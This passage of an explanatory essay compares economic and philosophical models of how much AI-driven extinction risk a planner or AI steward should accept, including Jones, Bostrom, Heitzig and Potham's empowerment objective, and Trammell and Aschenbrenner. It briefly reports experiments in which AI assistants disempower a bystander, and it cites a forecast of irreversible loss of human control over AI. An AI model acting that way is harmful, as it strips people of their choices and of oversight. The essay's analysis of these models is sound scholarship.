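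*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows that how much extinction weighs in the total depends on whether later years are discounted. If later years count in full, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so it is better than any future that ends. With discounting, faster growth may be worth having even if extinction is certain to follow eventually.

Longer lives reverse Jones's result. In one of his examples, the combined rate is 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent with it, because fewer people die each year. The future with AI therefore counts for about eleven times as much, and the planner accepts a 91 per cent risk of extinction. The birth rate stays fixed in this example, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever.

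Population growth can bring back the problem of repeated bets. Houlden's (2024) forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, extends the model by letting the population grow while the AI runs. If the population grows by n per cent a year, the planner behaves as though the yearly extinction risk were only δ − n. Once n reaches δ, running the AI for another year is at least as good as stopping, however many years have already passed. A planner who keeps running the AI for this reason makes extinction almost certain.

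Another post, *Modifying Jones’ “AI Dilemma” Model*, warns that a society using such a rule for repeated decisions "ensures ruin". The post also modifies the model so that additional people count for less as the population grows. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the planner accepts a risk of 52 per cent when everyone counts fully, 36 per cent when the total depends on the logarithm of population, and 8 per cent under a more sharply curved formula. For simplicity, the logarithmic calculation sets today's population to 1. This gives today's population a score of 0, the same as extinction, whereas the natural logarithm of eight billion is about 23. Using the real population would make extinction a much greater loss.

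### The option of waiting

Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out delay and spending on safety. It may be best to wait while research makes AI safer, and to apply his calculations only once the risk cannot be reduced further.

Houlden added some of what Jones's first version left out, including economic growth without AI. In Jones's version, growth ends when the AI stops, which makes stopping look worse than it is. If consumption still grows by 2 per cent a year without AI, a planner with nearly logarithmic utility who faces a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. The accumulated risk falls from about 31 per cent to 14 per cent.

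Houlden also tested a six-month pause that lowers the later yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. With AI-driven growth of 30 per cent a year, the effect ranged from a loss of roughly 0.4 per cent of the future's discounted value to a gain of 3.27 per cent. The pause helped only when well-being was close to logarithmic, and then only if discounting was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. When the planner could choose the length of the pause, waiting 5 or 13 years was best under some settings. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for these longer pauses, and said that the corrected version finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed.

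In an earlier model by Binder (2021), *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, waiting makes sense only while a year of research cuts the launch risk by more than the background risk humanity faces that year. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, it is worth waiting a year to cut the launch risk from 5 per cent to 4.8, but not to cut it from 1 per cent to 0.95. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

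Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of his simulations, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of national output each year for a decade, even if future generations count for nothing, and the optimal share averages more than 8 per cent. Placing a finite value on life therefore supports very large spending on safety in this model, although it permits a one-in-three gamble in another.

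### People who are alive now

Bostrom's early work made a strong numerical case for patience, but his more recent calculations point towards much shorter delays. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will probably die within decades.

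He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately raises average life expectancy, compared with never launching it, when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any extinction risk below 97.1 per cent. This is the break-even formula again, with years of life in place of bits: the gain is 1,360 years, and 1,360/1,400 is 97.1 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 20/60, or one third. A steward that summed bits over the lives of existing people would reach almost the same result, since doubling their options from 30 bits to 31 on top of the longer lives would raise the limit only to 97.2 per cent.

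The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is not a recommended level of risk. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best launch date depends on how quickly research makes the launch safer. About one in forty existing people would die during each year of delay, so a further year is worthwhile only if it lowers the launch risk by about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat less when the risk is high. In one case from the tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. The best delay is shorter when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small.

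Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year lengthens these two delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years. Bostrom also combines this discount rate with mild risk aversion over years of life and the assumption that life after a successful launch is twice as good. With the same rate of safety progress and a starting risk of 20 per cent or more, the risk at the best launch date is still between 18 and 22 per cent. If research halves the remaining risk each year, the risk at the best launch date is about 4 per cent.

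He expects safety research to move fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Old, sick and poor people tend to benefit from an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worse off usually shortens the delay.

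Counting only existing people, a reduction of one percentage point in extinction risk is worth a delay of about five months. In Bostrom's 2003 calculation, which counted all future people, the same reduction was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two results are compatible because they concern different populations.

The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the 2026 paper as an argument for speeding up AI, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter on the forum version expected people to quote the surgery comparison as general support for acceleration while ignoring its assumptions. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it might form one part of a more complex moral view.

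How much that part would matter depends on how a steward combines the two standpoints. If the steward adds up years of life, the billions of future years far outweigh the interests of people alive today, and the acceptable delay is again measured in millions of years. If the steward scores each standpoint on its own scale, from extinction to full success, and weights them equally, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about ten months.

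## The view that the total should be averse to inequality and risk

A plain sum of bits doesn't depend on who holds the power. A steward using it could take all 10 bits from one person if that gave 11 more to someone who already had 30. Under a plain sum, a large enough gain can also justify any risk of extinction short of certainty. A curve that flattens as people become more powerful can remove both features, as long as it flattens towards a limit.

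Heitzig and Potham build such a curve into their 2026 objective. They start from axioms, properties that a measure of human power ought to have, and work out which formulas satisfy them. They first measure how well a person could attain a single goal, then that person's power across all goals, then everyone's power at one moment, and finally humanity's power over the long term.

### From one goal to one person

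A goal, in this framework, is a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained. A person's goal-attainment capability, C, is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the world has come to an end state without it. Otherwise,

C = γₕ × (expected value of C one step later),

where γₕ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If someone's only chance of attaining a goal is an 80 per cent chance three steps from now, and γₕ is 0.99, their capability is 0.99³ × 0.8, or about 0.78. The expected value relies on a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal, mistakes included. The AI system doesn't need to know which goal they really have.

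The axioms require C to depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, and to be zero exactly when the person has no chance of success. More than one formula satisfies these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham use the simplest.

Individual power, I, combines the capabilities for every possible goal:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) gives more weight to outcomes that a person can reliably bring about. With ζ = 2, the preferred value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different results in all, can attain each result with probability one half, and so has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

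An axiom that reliable goals are preferable to uncertain ones requires ζ to be greater than 1. The logarithm comes from an axiom that power adds across parts of life that do not affect each other. Someone with 4 options at work and 8 at home has 32 combinations, and the axiom requires their power to be 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a further reason to count goals instead of channel capacity. It shows that an assistant that maximizes channel capacity can choose to give a person wide influence over things irrelevant to all their possible goals, even when it could have let them attain every one of those goals.

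### Protecting the least powerful

The present total, P, combines everyone's individual power at one moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

When the parameter ξ (xi) is 1, each person's term is 1 divided by their number of options. Someone with two options contributes a half, and someone with a million options contributes a millionth. The terms therefore measure disempowerment, and the minus sign makes the total higher when their sum is smaller.

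With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a total P of 1 bit. If one gives a bit to the other, the plain sum stays the same, but P falls to 0.68 bits. P cannot exceed ξ times the power of the least powerful person, so with ξ = 1, one person stuck at 1 bit keeps humanity's total at or below 1 bit, however powerful everyone else becomes. As ξ grows, the ranking approaches the strict egalitarian rule that scores humanity by its least powerful member.

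Heitzig and Potham worry mainly that people will lose power, so they do not want the most powerful to carry much weight. Their "disempowerment focus" axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged. Their Proposition 4 shows that the formula for P follows from their other axioms and either one of two fairness principles. Under inequality aversion, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. Under limited trade-off, no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who was equally powerful.

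The experiments by Yang and colleagues give this worry some support. On identical layouts, the assistant's objective greatly affected how often it disempowered the bystander, and more capable assistants did not always do so more often. If the harm depends so much on the objective, it makes sense to build protection for the weak into the objective.

Corollary 4.1 in the 2026 paper gives the extent of this protection. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to k other people who started at 1 bit can make up for the loss, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this covers one other person. If two people each have one binary choice, their combined disempowerment is ½ + ½ = 1. If one loses that choice, that person alone contributes 1 and the other still contributes more than zero, so the total is worse however much the other gains.

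Heitzig and Potham defend this by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that some choices should stay with a person whatever others would gain by overriding them. They accept that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme. But with ξ = 1, the corollary protects a person's last binary choice against gains to only one other person, and large enough gains to two others could outweigh it. Protecting that choice against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33.

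The protection is much stronger when people start with more. If everyone has I bits, then by the same algebra, gains to as many as 2^(ξI) − 1 others, however large, cannot make up for one person's fall to 0. At 20 bits with ξ = 1, that is about a million people, so giving unlimited power to everyone else could still justify leaving about 7,600 of eight billion people with no choices. With ξ = 2, it could not justify doing this to even one person.

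### From one moment to the long term

The remaining formulas cover time and uncertainty. For one possible course of events,

T = −log₂ Σ γᵣ^(u−t) 2^(−ηP(u)),

where t is the present, the sum runs over each moment u from the present onwards, and γᵣ is the AI system's own discount factor. The parameter η (eta) controls aversion to inequality over time. A larger value favours a steady level of power over one that swings between high and low. The long-term total, L, then combines all the possible courses of events:

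L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)].

E stands for expected value, and ρ (rho) controls aversion to uncertainty. When ρ is 1, and only then, a computer can calculate L one step at a time, working backwards from the future.

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham used no separate parameter for uncertainty. They took the ordinary expected value of the disempowerment terms, which is equivalent to setting ρ to 1. They recommended a ξ of at least 1 and an η above 1, and set ξ to 1 and η to 1.1 in a small gridworld experiment.

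### The risk cap

Heitzig and Potham do not discuss extinction in the 2026 paper, but the calculation below follows from their formulas once extinction has a score. Their coverage axiom, under which every state of the world fulfils some possible goal, keeps everyone's power at 0 bits or above. The closest case for which they work out numbers is a permanent coma, in the supplement to the 2025 paper. The person in the coma can attain only one goal, staying alive, and has 0 bits at every later step. Extinction would put everyone at 0 bits permanently.

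At a single moment, this makes the total behave much like a plain sum. With eight billion people at 20 bits each and ξ = 1, P is about −12.9 bits. The research programme would raise P to −11.9 and extinction would lower it to −32.9, so the loss is still twenty times the gain. The extra caution comes from how L treats uncertainty.

Suppose a project would raise everyone permanently from I bits to J bits but carries a probability p of extinction. Population size and discounting multiply every outcome's term by the same factor, so they cancel. Each outcome is left with a disempowerment score of 2^(−aI), where a is the product ρξη. The score is 1 for extinction and approaches 0 as power grows without limit. The steward should accept the project if it lowers the expected score:

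(1 − p) 2^(−aJ) + p < 2^(−aI).

Solving for p gives the break-even risk:

p* = (2^(−aI) − 2^(−aJ)) / (1 − 2^(−aJ)).

However large J becomes, p* never exceeds

2^(−ρξηI).

With all three parameters at 1, this risk cap is 1 in 1,024 at 10 bits, about one in a million at 20 bits and about one in a billion at 30. Someone with a million options has a disempowerment score of one millionth. Gaining unlimited power would lower that score by only one millionth, whereas extinction would raise it to 1.

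For the research programme, which doubles everyone's options from 20 bits, the break-even risk is about 1 in 2.1 million, compared with 1 in 21 under a plain sum. If the programme only brings the discovery forward by thirty years, and γᵣ is 0.99 a year, the break-even risk falls to about 1 in 8 million. A permanent thousandfold gain in options comes within a tenth of a per cent of the cap, so larger gains add very little.

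Each additional bit of empowerment that people already have halves the maximum risk the rule allows. As empowerment rises from 10 to 30 bits, the break-even risk for a doubling falls by a factor of about a million under this rule, compared with a fall from 1 in 11 to 1 in 31 under a plain sum.

This caution limits the total risk of repeated bets. If a steward accepts one doubling after another, each at its break-even risk, every bet carries about half the risk of the one before, so the risk of the whole series never exceeds the cap that applied at the start. Starting from 20 bits, humanity has a better than 99.9999 per cent chance of surviving even an endless series of doublings, whereas under a plain sum the chance falls towards zero.

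In Heitzig and Potham's example of a recurring danger, a robot decides whether to let someone keep a pill that causes a permanent coma. Merely having the pill is worth some fraction v of an extra option. If the person has 100 other options and γᵣ is 0.99, the robot lets them keep it only if the chance that they take it is below about v in a million at each step. Applying the same formula to a whole species whose members each have a million options gives a limit of about v in 100 trillion at each step.

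In another example in the same supplement, a robot opens boxes of switches and hands the useful ones to a human, but some switches destroy the world. The robot might press one of these by mistake because Heitzig and Potham want it to maximize its objective only softly, which means it sometimes acts at random. If each box contains a larger share of these switches than the last, the expected loss eventually matches the gain from new switches, and the robot should stop opening boxes. Heitzig and Potham do not work out how small the risk would have to be.

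### When people are unequal

The cap above assumes that everyone has the same power. If they do not, the people with the fewest options largely determine the result. Suppose one person in a thousand (eight million people) has only one binary choice, and everyone else has 20 bits of power. With all three parameters at 1, the average disempowerment score is then about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in a million.

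The rule would allow a project that raised those eight million people to 20 bits at an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 2,000. That is roughly a thousand times the risk it allows for doubling everybody's options when all start at 20 bits. At that risk, the project would cause four million expected deaths to help eight million people. A steward who is averse to inequality would therefore be extremely cautious about general progress but would accept a surprisingly large risk to rescue people who are badly off.

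### How the model represents extinction

The size of the cap depends on the claim that extinction scores 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the coverage axiom because they study periods of interaction that begin before a person has attained any goal. All of that person's capabilities can then be zero, which makes individual power minus infinity. If an extinct population also scored minus infinity, the cap would be zero, and the steward would face the same ties between options as under an infinite weight on extinction.

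Coverage also doesn't stop extinction from scoring above 0, because an empty world satisfies the goals of ending war, stopping pollution and leaving the forests alone. If a steward's list of possible goals included 1,024 that an empty world satisfies, everyone would have 10 bits after extinction. The cap for people who now have 20 bits would then rise from one in a million to one in 1,024. Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025 using goals that do not overlap, which would avoid this.

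Another difficulty is that the 2026 formulas add up disempowerment only until the world reaches an end state. If extinction is an end state in the steward's model, the formulas count a single moment at 0 bits and add nothing afterwards. A future of all-powerful people would also add nothing, so the time after extinction would count the same as time in which everybody had unlimited power.

With a γᵣ of 0.99, this mistake would make the cap at 20 bits a hundred times higher, or about one in 10,500. If γᵣ were close enough to 1, extinction would score better than continuing as now, because each further year at 20 bits adds a little disempowerment. The model must therefore run an extinct world for as long as a living one, as the coma example does by repeating the coma forever. Leaving the dead out of the sum over people would cause a similar problem.

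### How the cap depends on a choice

Anyone who accepts the axioms about people, including one of the two fairness principles, must accept the bounded curve in P. The axioms about time and uncertainty are less restrictive. Under Proposition 5, the steward can add up P over time without any curve, favour steady power, or favour uneven power. Under Proposition 6, L can be the ordinary expected value of T, a risk-averse version with positive ρ, or a risk-seeking version with negative ρ. Heitzig and Potham choose steady power and risk aversion.

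If the steward keeps their formula for time, T for a lasting level of power is ξηI plus a constant that is the same for every outcome. A steward who maximizes the ordinary expected value of T then accepts the project when (1 − p)J > I, or p < (J − I)/J, which is also the threshold for a plain sum of bits. With ρ = −1 and the other parameters at 1, the steward maximizes the expected number of options and accepts a risk of about 50 per cent for a doubling.

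The table shows the highest extinction risk that each version accepts, with ξ and η at 1.

| Treatment of uncertainty | Doubling from 10 bits | Doubling from 20 bits | Doubling from 30 bits | Unlimited gain from 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, ρ = −1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Any risk below 100% |
| Expected value of T | 9.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | Any risk below 100% |
| Slightly risk-averse, ρ = 0.1 | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 25% |
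| Risk-averse, ρ = 1 | 1 in 2,047 | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 2.1 billion | 1 in 1.05 million |

As ρ approaches zero, the risk-averse rule approaches the plain sum, so a steward's designer could choose almost any degree of caution between the two. The formula for time also matters. If the steward added up P over time but kept ρ = 1, a γᵣ of 0.99 would give a cap of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ at 20 bits, because the exponent would include a hundred steps' worth of lost bits.

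### Whether the reasons apply to a whole civilization

Heitzig and Potham give only brief reasons for their choices about time and uncertainty. They choose a positive η because they want the AI system to reduce inequality over time, and a positive ρ because they want it to reduce uncertainty. In the situations they analyse, reducing uncertainty clearly helps people. Someone who knows what each of a robot's buttons will do can plan better, and Heitzig and Potham prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their robot will commit to what each button does.

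That proof also works without a positive ρ, however. It requires only that the long-term total rise when people become better able to attain their goals, and an ordinary expected value of T meets that condition too. The results on how many options to offer and how often to ask for confirmation depend on individual power, not on ρ. Much of the helpful behaviour would therefore remain without risk aversion at the level of the whole species.

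Wanting less uncertainty is also only a reason to make ρ positive, since 0.1 would serve that purpose as well as 1. The reason for choosing exactly 1 is that it makes L easier to compute. That is sensible when programming a robot for a gridworld, but it has no bearing on how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

Minimal individual rights also do not show that people should refuse a small shared risk taken for their own benefit. Corollary 4.1 concerns a person who loses so that somebody else can gain, but in the research programme everyone faces the same risk and stands to receive the same benefit. The argument from rights is stronger when a project endangers everyone but benefits only a few.

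People's own choices suggest that the cap is very strict. At the value of $10 million per life that Jones uses, people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for about $10. At 20 bits, a steward with all three parameters at 1 would refuse to expose them to that risk even to give them unlimited options. The cap comes entirely from the shape of the curve and the position of the zero. Population size and the length of the future cancel out, so the cap doesn't reflect any judgement that extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves, though it may well be.

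Jones's model with γ = 2 has the same curve, but its cap is 1 in 7 because on his scale life is no better than death at one seventh of today's average consumption. The steward places death at a single outcome, a millionth of today's options. Reproducing Jones's cap at 20 bits would require ρξη to be about 0.14 instead of 1.

The cap also depends heavily on how finely the steward describes the world. A finer description could turn everyone's 20 bits into 30 without changing anybody's life. This would make a plain sum only somewhat more cautious, but with all three parameters at 1, it would lower the cap from one in a million to one in a billion. A designer could offset this by choosing smaller parameters for a finer description, but then the parameters could not represent a general attitude to risk.

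The same curve permits harsh measures against extinction. In MacAskill and Assadi's example of a world government, a plain sum would justify taking at most 0.2 of each person's 20 bits (about a million options) to remove the 1 per cent risk of extinction. With all three parameters at 1, Heitzig and Potham's formula would justify cutting everyone to about 100 options, even though it is designed to prevent disempowerment.

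The cap does have the practical advantage of making exaggeration less useful. A developer who wants permission for a dangerous project has a reason to exaggerate its benefits, and under a plain sum they can always justify a bigger risk by promising more. Under a cap, promising a billion times today's options justifies almost no more risk than promising a thousand times. This is a good reason for some limit on the risk a steward accepts, though the limit need not be one in a million or halve with each extra bit.

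The three parameters need not be equal, but the main version of the formula makes it hard for a steward to protect the weak without also becoming more cautious about extinction. With ξ at 33, the value that protects a last binary choice against everyone else on Earth, and the other parameters at 1, the cap at 20 bits would be 2⁻⁶⁶⁰. An alternative in the appendix to the 2026 paper works out each person's long-term power first, then combines the results across people. When everyone has equal power, ξ drops out of this version's extinction calculation and the cap becomes 2^(−ρηI), so a steward could protect the least powerful as strongly as it liked and set its caution about extinction separately. Heitzig and Potham kept the original order mainly for practical reasons, including that it gives a measure of everyone's power at a single moment.

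## The view that avoiding risk is itself dangerous and costly

With all three parameters at 1, Heitzig and Potham's rule blocks the research programme if its extinction risk is above about one in two million. If the steward refuses the programme, wars, engineered diseases and other dangers remain. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an entry on a forum about technological progress, describes the decision as a choice between two risks, not between risk and safety. Supporters of this view add that refusal has a downside even when nothing goes wrong, because people never use options they only preserve.

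### What refusal leaves in place

Suppose the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Humanity's chance of surviving the next century is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5 per cent. Now suppose a project carries a one-off extinction risk of 0.5 per cent but halves the background risk if it succeeds. It might be a worldwide system for stopping new diseases that requires some dangerous experiments to build. The chance of surviving the century becomes

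0.995 × 0.9995¹⁰⁰ = 94.6 per cent.

A steward that cared only about survival over the century, or gave it strict priority over other goals, should accept this project, even if the one-off risk were as high as about 4.9 per cent. The project removes about 0.05 percentage points of risk a year, so it takes ten years to make up for the 0.5 points it adds at the start. A steward that looked only five years ahead would therefore refuse it.

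The result also depends on the background risk, which is very uncertain. The 0.1 per cent figure comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. According to the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern exaggerated it at least tenfold. At 0.01 per cent a year, humanity's chance of surviving the century is 99.0 per cent with or without the project. If the only background risk were natural disasters, which have a less than one in 870,000 chance of causing extinction each year, the project would take at least 8,700 years to make up for the risk it adds.

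*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses low estimates like these to argue for delay. It calculates that postponing superintelligence by one year would cut the risk from AI by about 1 per cent and raise the risk from natural disasters by only 0.0001 per cent. Adding the risks of nuclear war (about one in 1,000 per century) and environmental damage does not change the conclusion. The comparison leaves out engineered pandemics, which could make waiting more dangerous.

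The objection about unused options applies at any level of background risk. Total empowerment counts an option whether or not anyone takes it, so it can favour saving money and never spending it. If a steward refuses a project every year to keep the choice open, people never benefit from having the choice. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has an even chance of being gone within about 700 years, along with every option the steward preserved.

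A defender of empowerment could reply that people should decide for themselves when to use their options. That is a good answer for personal savings, but here the steward prevents the use. People also cannot reliably bring about an outcome that the steward will always block, so it should not count towards their empowerment. Keeping an option open is worthwhile if waiting makes the project safer or reveals something new about it. As in Binder's model, each year of waiting then has to reduce the project's risk by more than that year's background risk.

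### Dangers that last and dangers that come once

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents the most developed case for faster technological development. It examines whether speeding up makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely in the long run, and separates two sources of danger. State risk comes from living with a technology, such as existing nuclear weapons, and builds up each year. Transition risk comes from developing something new, and each advance adds it once.

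The total state risk is the sum of the yearly hazard (the chance of catastrophe per year) over all future years. If the total is X, the chance of survival is e^(−X). A stage of technology with a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year adds 0.1 to X if it lasts 50 years, but only 0.05 if civilization moves through it twice as fast. Moving faster raises the chance of surviving that stage from 90.5 to 95.1 per cent.

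Faster progress also brings the next stage sooner, and that stage may be more dangerous, so people alive at the time could easily conclude that the acceleration had made them less safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that civilization would have had to pass through the dangerous stage anyway. If the hazard eventually falls quickly enough for X to be finite, moving faster reduces X. If it does not, catastrophe is eventually certain, so faster progress can't make it more likely. They acknowledge that acceleration can still bring an inevitable catastrophe closer, which would matter to a steward that adds up empowerment year by year.

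Permanent stagnation keeps the hazard above zero forever, so in this model it makes catastrophe certain. Returning to the technology of 1924 might make the hazard much lower at first, but this would not last, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Speed makes no difference to transition risk if each advance is equally dangerous whenever it happens. Suppose humanity will make ten more advances, each with a 0.5 per cent risk of causing extinction. The chance of surviving all ten is 95.1 per cent whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping after five would avoid the risk from the other five, but only delaying them would not.

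Background risk and the risk of each advance usually occur together. If the ten advances take a century and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year until the last is complete, the chance of survival is 86.1 per cent. Completing them in 50 years raises it to 90.5 per cent. But if working twice as fast also doubles the risk of each advance, because researchers run more experiments at once and check them less carefully, the benefit of speed is lost and the chance falls back to 86.0 per cent.

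The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) accounts for both effects and concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Faster growth raises transition risk when the hazard increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, according to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper by the business newsletter 2PM. 2PM goes further and claims that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. The paper does not support that general claim, because slowing down reduces risk whenever growth is faster than the safest rate.

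### Spending on safety

The argument for speed is of little use if later stages of technology are no safer than earlier ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain in their 2024 version why later stages might be safer. As people become richer, they value another purchase less and their own survival more, so they spend more on safety.

In the model, a planner chooses the share x of potential consumption that people actually consume. The rest goes on safety, including whatever people give up when governments ban dangerous products. With technology at level A, the yearly hazard is

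δ = constant × A^α × x^β.

In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old level of consumption and put the whole gain into safety, x falls by half, which divides the doubled hazard by four and leaves it at half its original level. The model requires β to be greater than α, because otherwise people could not make themselves safer without consuming less.

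The planner spends nothing on safety at first, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. The hazard rises with technology until safety becomes worth buying, and later it falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the rise and fall in pollution that some economists find as countries grow richer. The planner does not need to care much about future generations for this to happen. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the coefficient of risk aversion from Jones's model, is greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard still falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe.

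The simulation sets γ to 1.5, technology growth to 2 per cent a year and today's hazard to about 0.1 per cent. The hazard starts to fall after roughly 25 more years, and humanity's chance of surviving forever is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A project that produced the leap would therefore raise the chance of survival only if its own extinction risk was below about 1.1 per cent.

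With these settings, people spend so much on safety that the share they consume eventually falls by 1.2 per cent a year, halving about every 58 years. By contrast, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think his figure greatly understates the real effort, since it omits the cost of regulation and much of the work on smaller disasters. Even so, their model requires people to give up most of what they could consume within a few generations of starting to spend on safety.

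### Where the case for speed fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result is not an argument against regulation, since much of the safety in their model comes from strict rules on risky technologies. The result also assumes that policy is, at least eventually, close to the planner's best choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a scenario in which advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risk and the hazard rises with consumption. In that scenario, faster growth increases the hazard, and nothing later reduces it.

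The result also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Suppose safety tools improve on a fixed schedule that scales the hazard by 1/t², where t is the number of years from now. If dangerous technology grows in proportion to the square root of t, total risk is finite. If it speeds up and grows in proportion to t^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

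The opposite policy is to hold back the dangerous technology while safety research continues. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this for a single AI developer. Extra time helps only if it is used well for safety research. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The developer could instead start by putting all its computing power into safety research, then follow its original development path up to a year late while using spare capacity for more safety work. The risk then falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only as productive as the policy requires to work as intended. Nobody has measured how productive such research is, so the size of the benefit is speculative.

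The philosopher David Thorstad also objected to an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model. He argued that the worst risks come from technology, not consumption, so wealthier people could not reduce them just by consuming less (Harris 2023, *Summary*). In later versions, the hazard depends directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection. Those versions still don't settle whether money can buy protection against the most dangerous technologies at anything like the assumed rate.

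### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad also argues that if background risk is high and stays high, preventing one danger achieves less than it seems to, because another is likely to end humanity soon afterwards. This challenges the idea that a high background risk makes preventing any particular danger more important.

To see why, suppose each year of human existence has the same value v and the background risk is r every year. Write F for the expected value of the future, including this year, if humanity survives this year's danger. That future consists of one year's value, followed by a chance of 1 − r of having the same prospect again next year:

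F = v + (1 − r)F, so F = v/r.

Removing this year's extinction risk raises the chance of receiving F from 1 − r to 1. The gain is r × F, which equals v, so removing the risk is worth one year of value however large the risk is. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent, this means avoiding a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 years of value, and at 1 per cent, a one-in-100 chance of losing 100 years.

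This greatly weakens Bostrom's 2003 argument for patience. With a constant background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the expected future is 1,000 years instead of a billion, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only ten years instead of 10 million. If the research programme only brings its discovery forward by thirty years, the break-even risk for a steward that adds up bits rises from about one in 700 million to one in 700.

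Thorstad tests whether more optimistic assumptions would restore the huge value of prevention. He assumes a pessimistic risk of 20 per cent per century. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times as much as the first, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value does not grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five ninths as much as the present century.

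His opponents reply that the risk will not stay constant. They think humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to prevent this, and that the danger will fall sharply if people survive it. Suppose the risk is 0.1 per cent a year for a century and one in a million a year after that. The expected future is about 905,000 years, and removing this year's risk adds about 905 years of value instead of one.

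Thorstad argues that this hypothesis lacks good support, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to provide some with their account of safety spending. But the hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. A steward that gave it a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise expected constant risk, would still value removing this year's risk at about 91 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of humanity surviving a billion years either very high or very low.

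The time of perils is harder to use as an argument for bold projects if the danger will pass anyway. Humanity then has a long future to lose, so a steward should be very careful with one-off risks. The thirty-year advance would break even at a one-off risk of about one in 640,000. The case for boldness is much stronger if the danger will pass only when people develop the technology that ends it.

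### Stagnation as a lost future

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom lists permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. He means a future in which humanity survives but never comes close to the productivity and control over nature that technology could give it. A steward that followed his maxipok rule would therefore have to count a permanent ban on progress as a possible catastrophe, even if the ban kept everyone alive.

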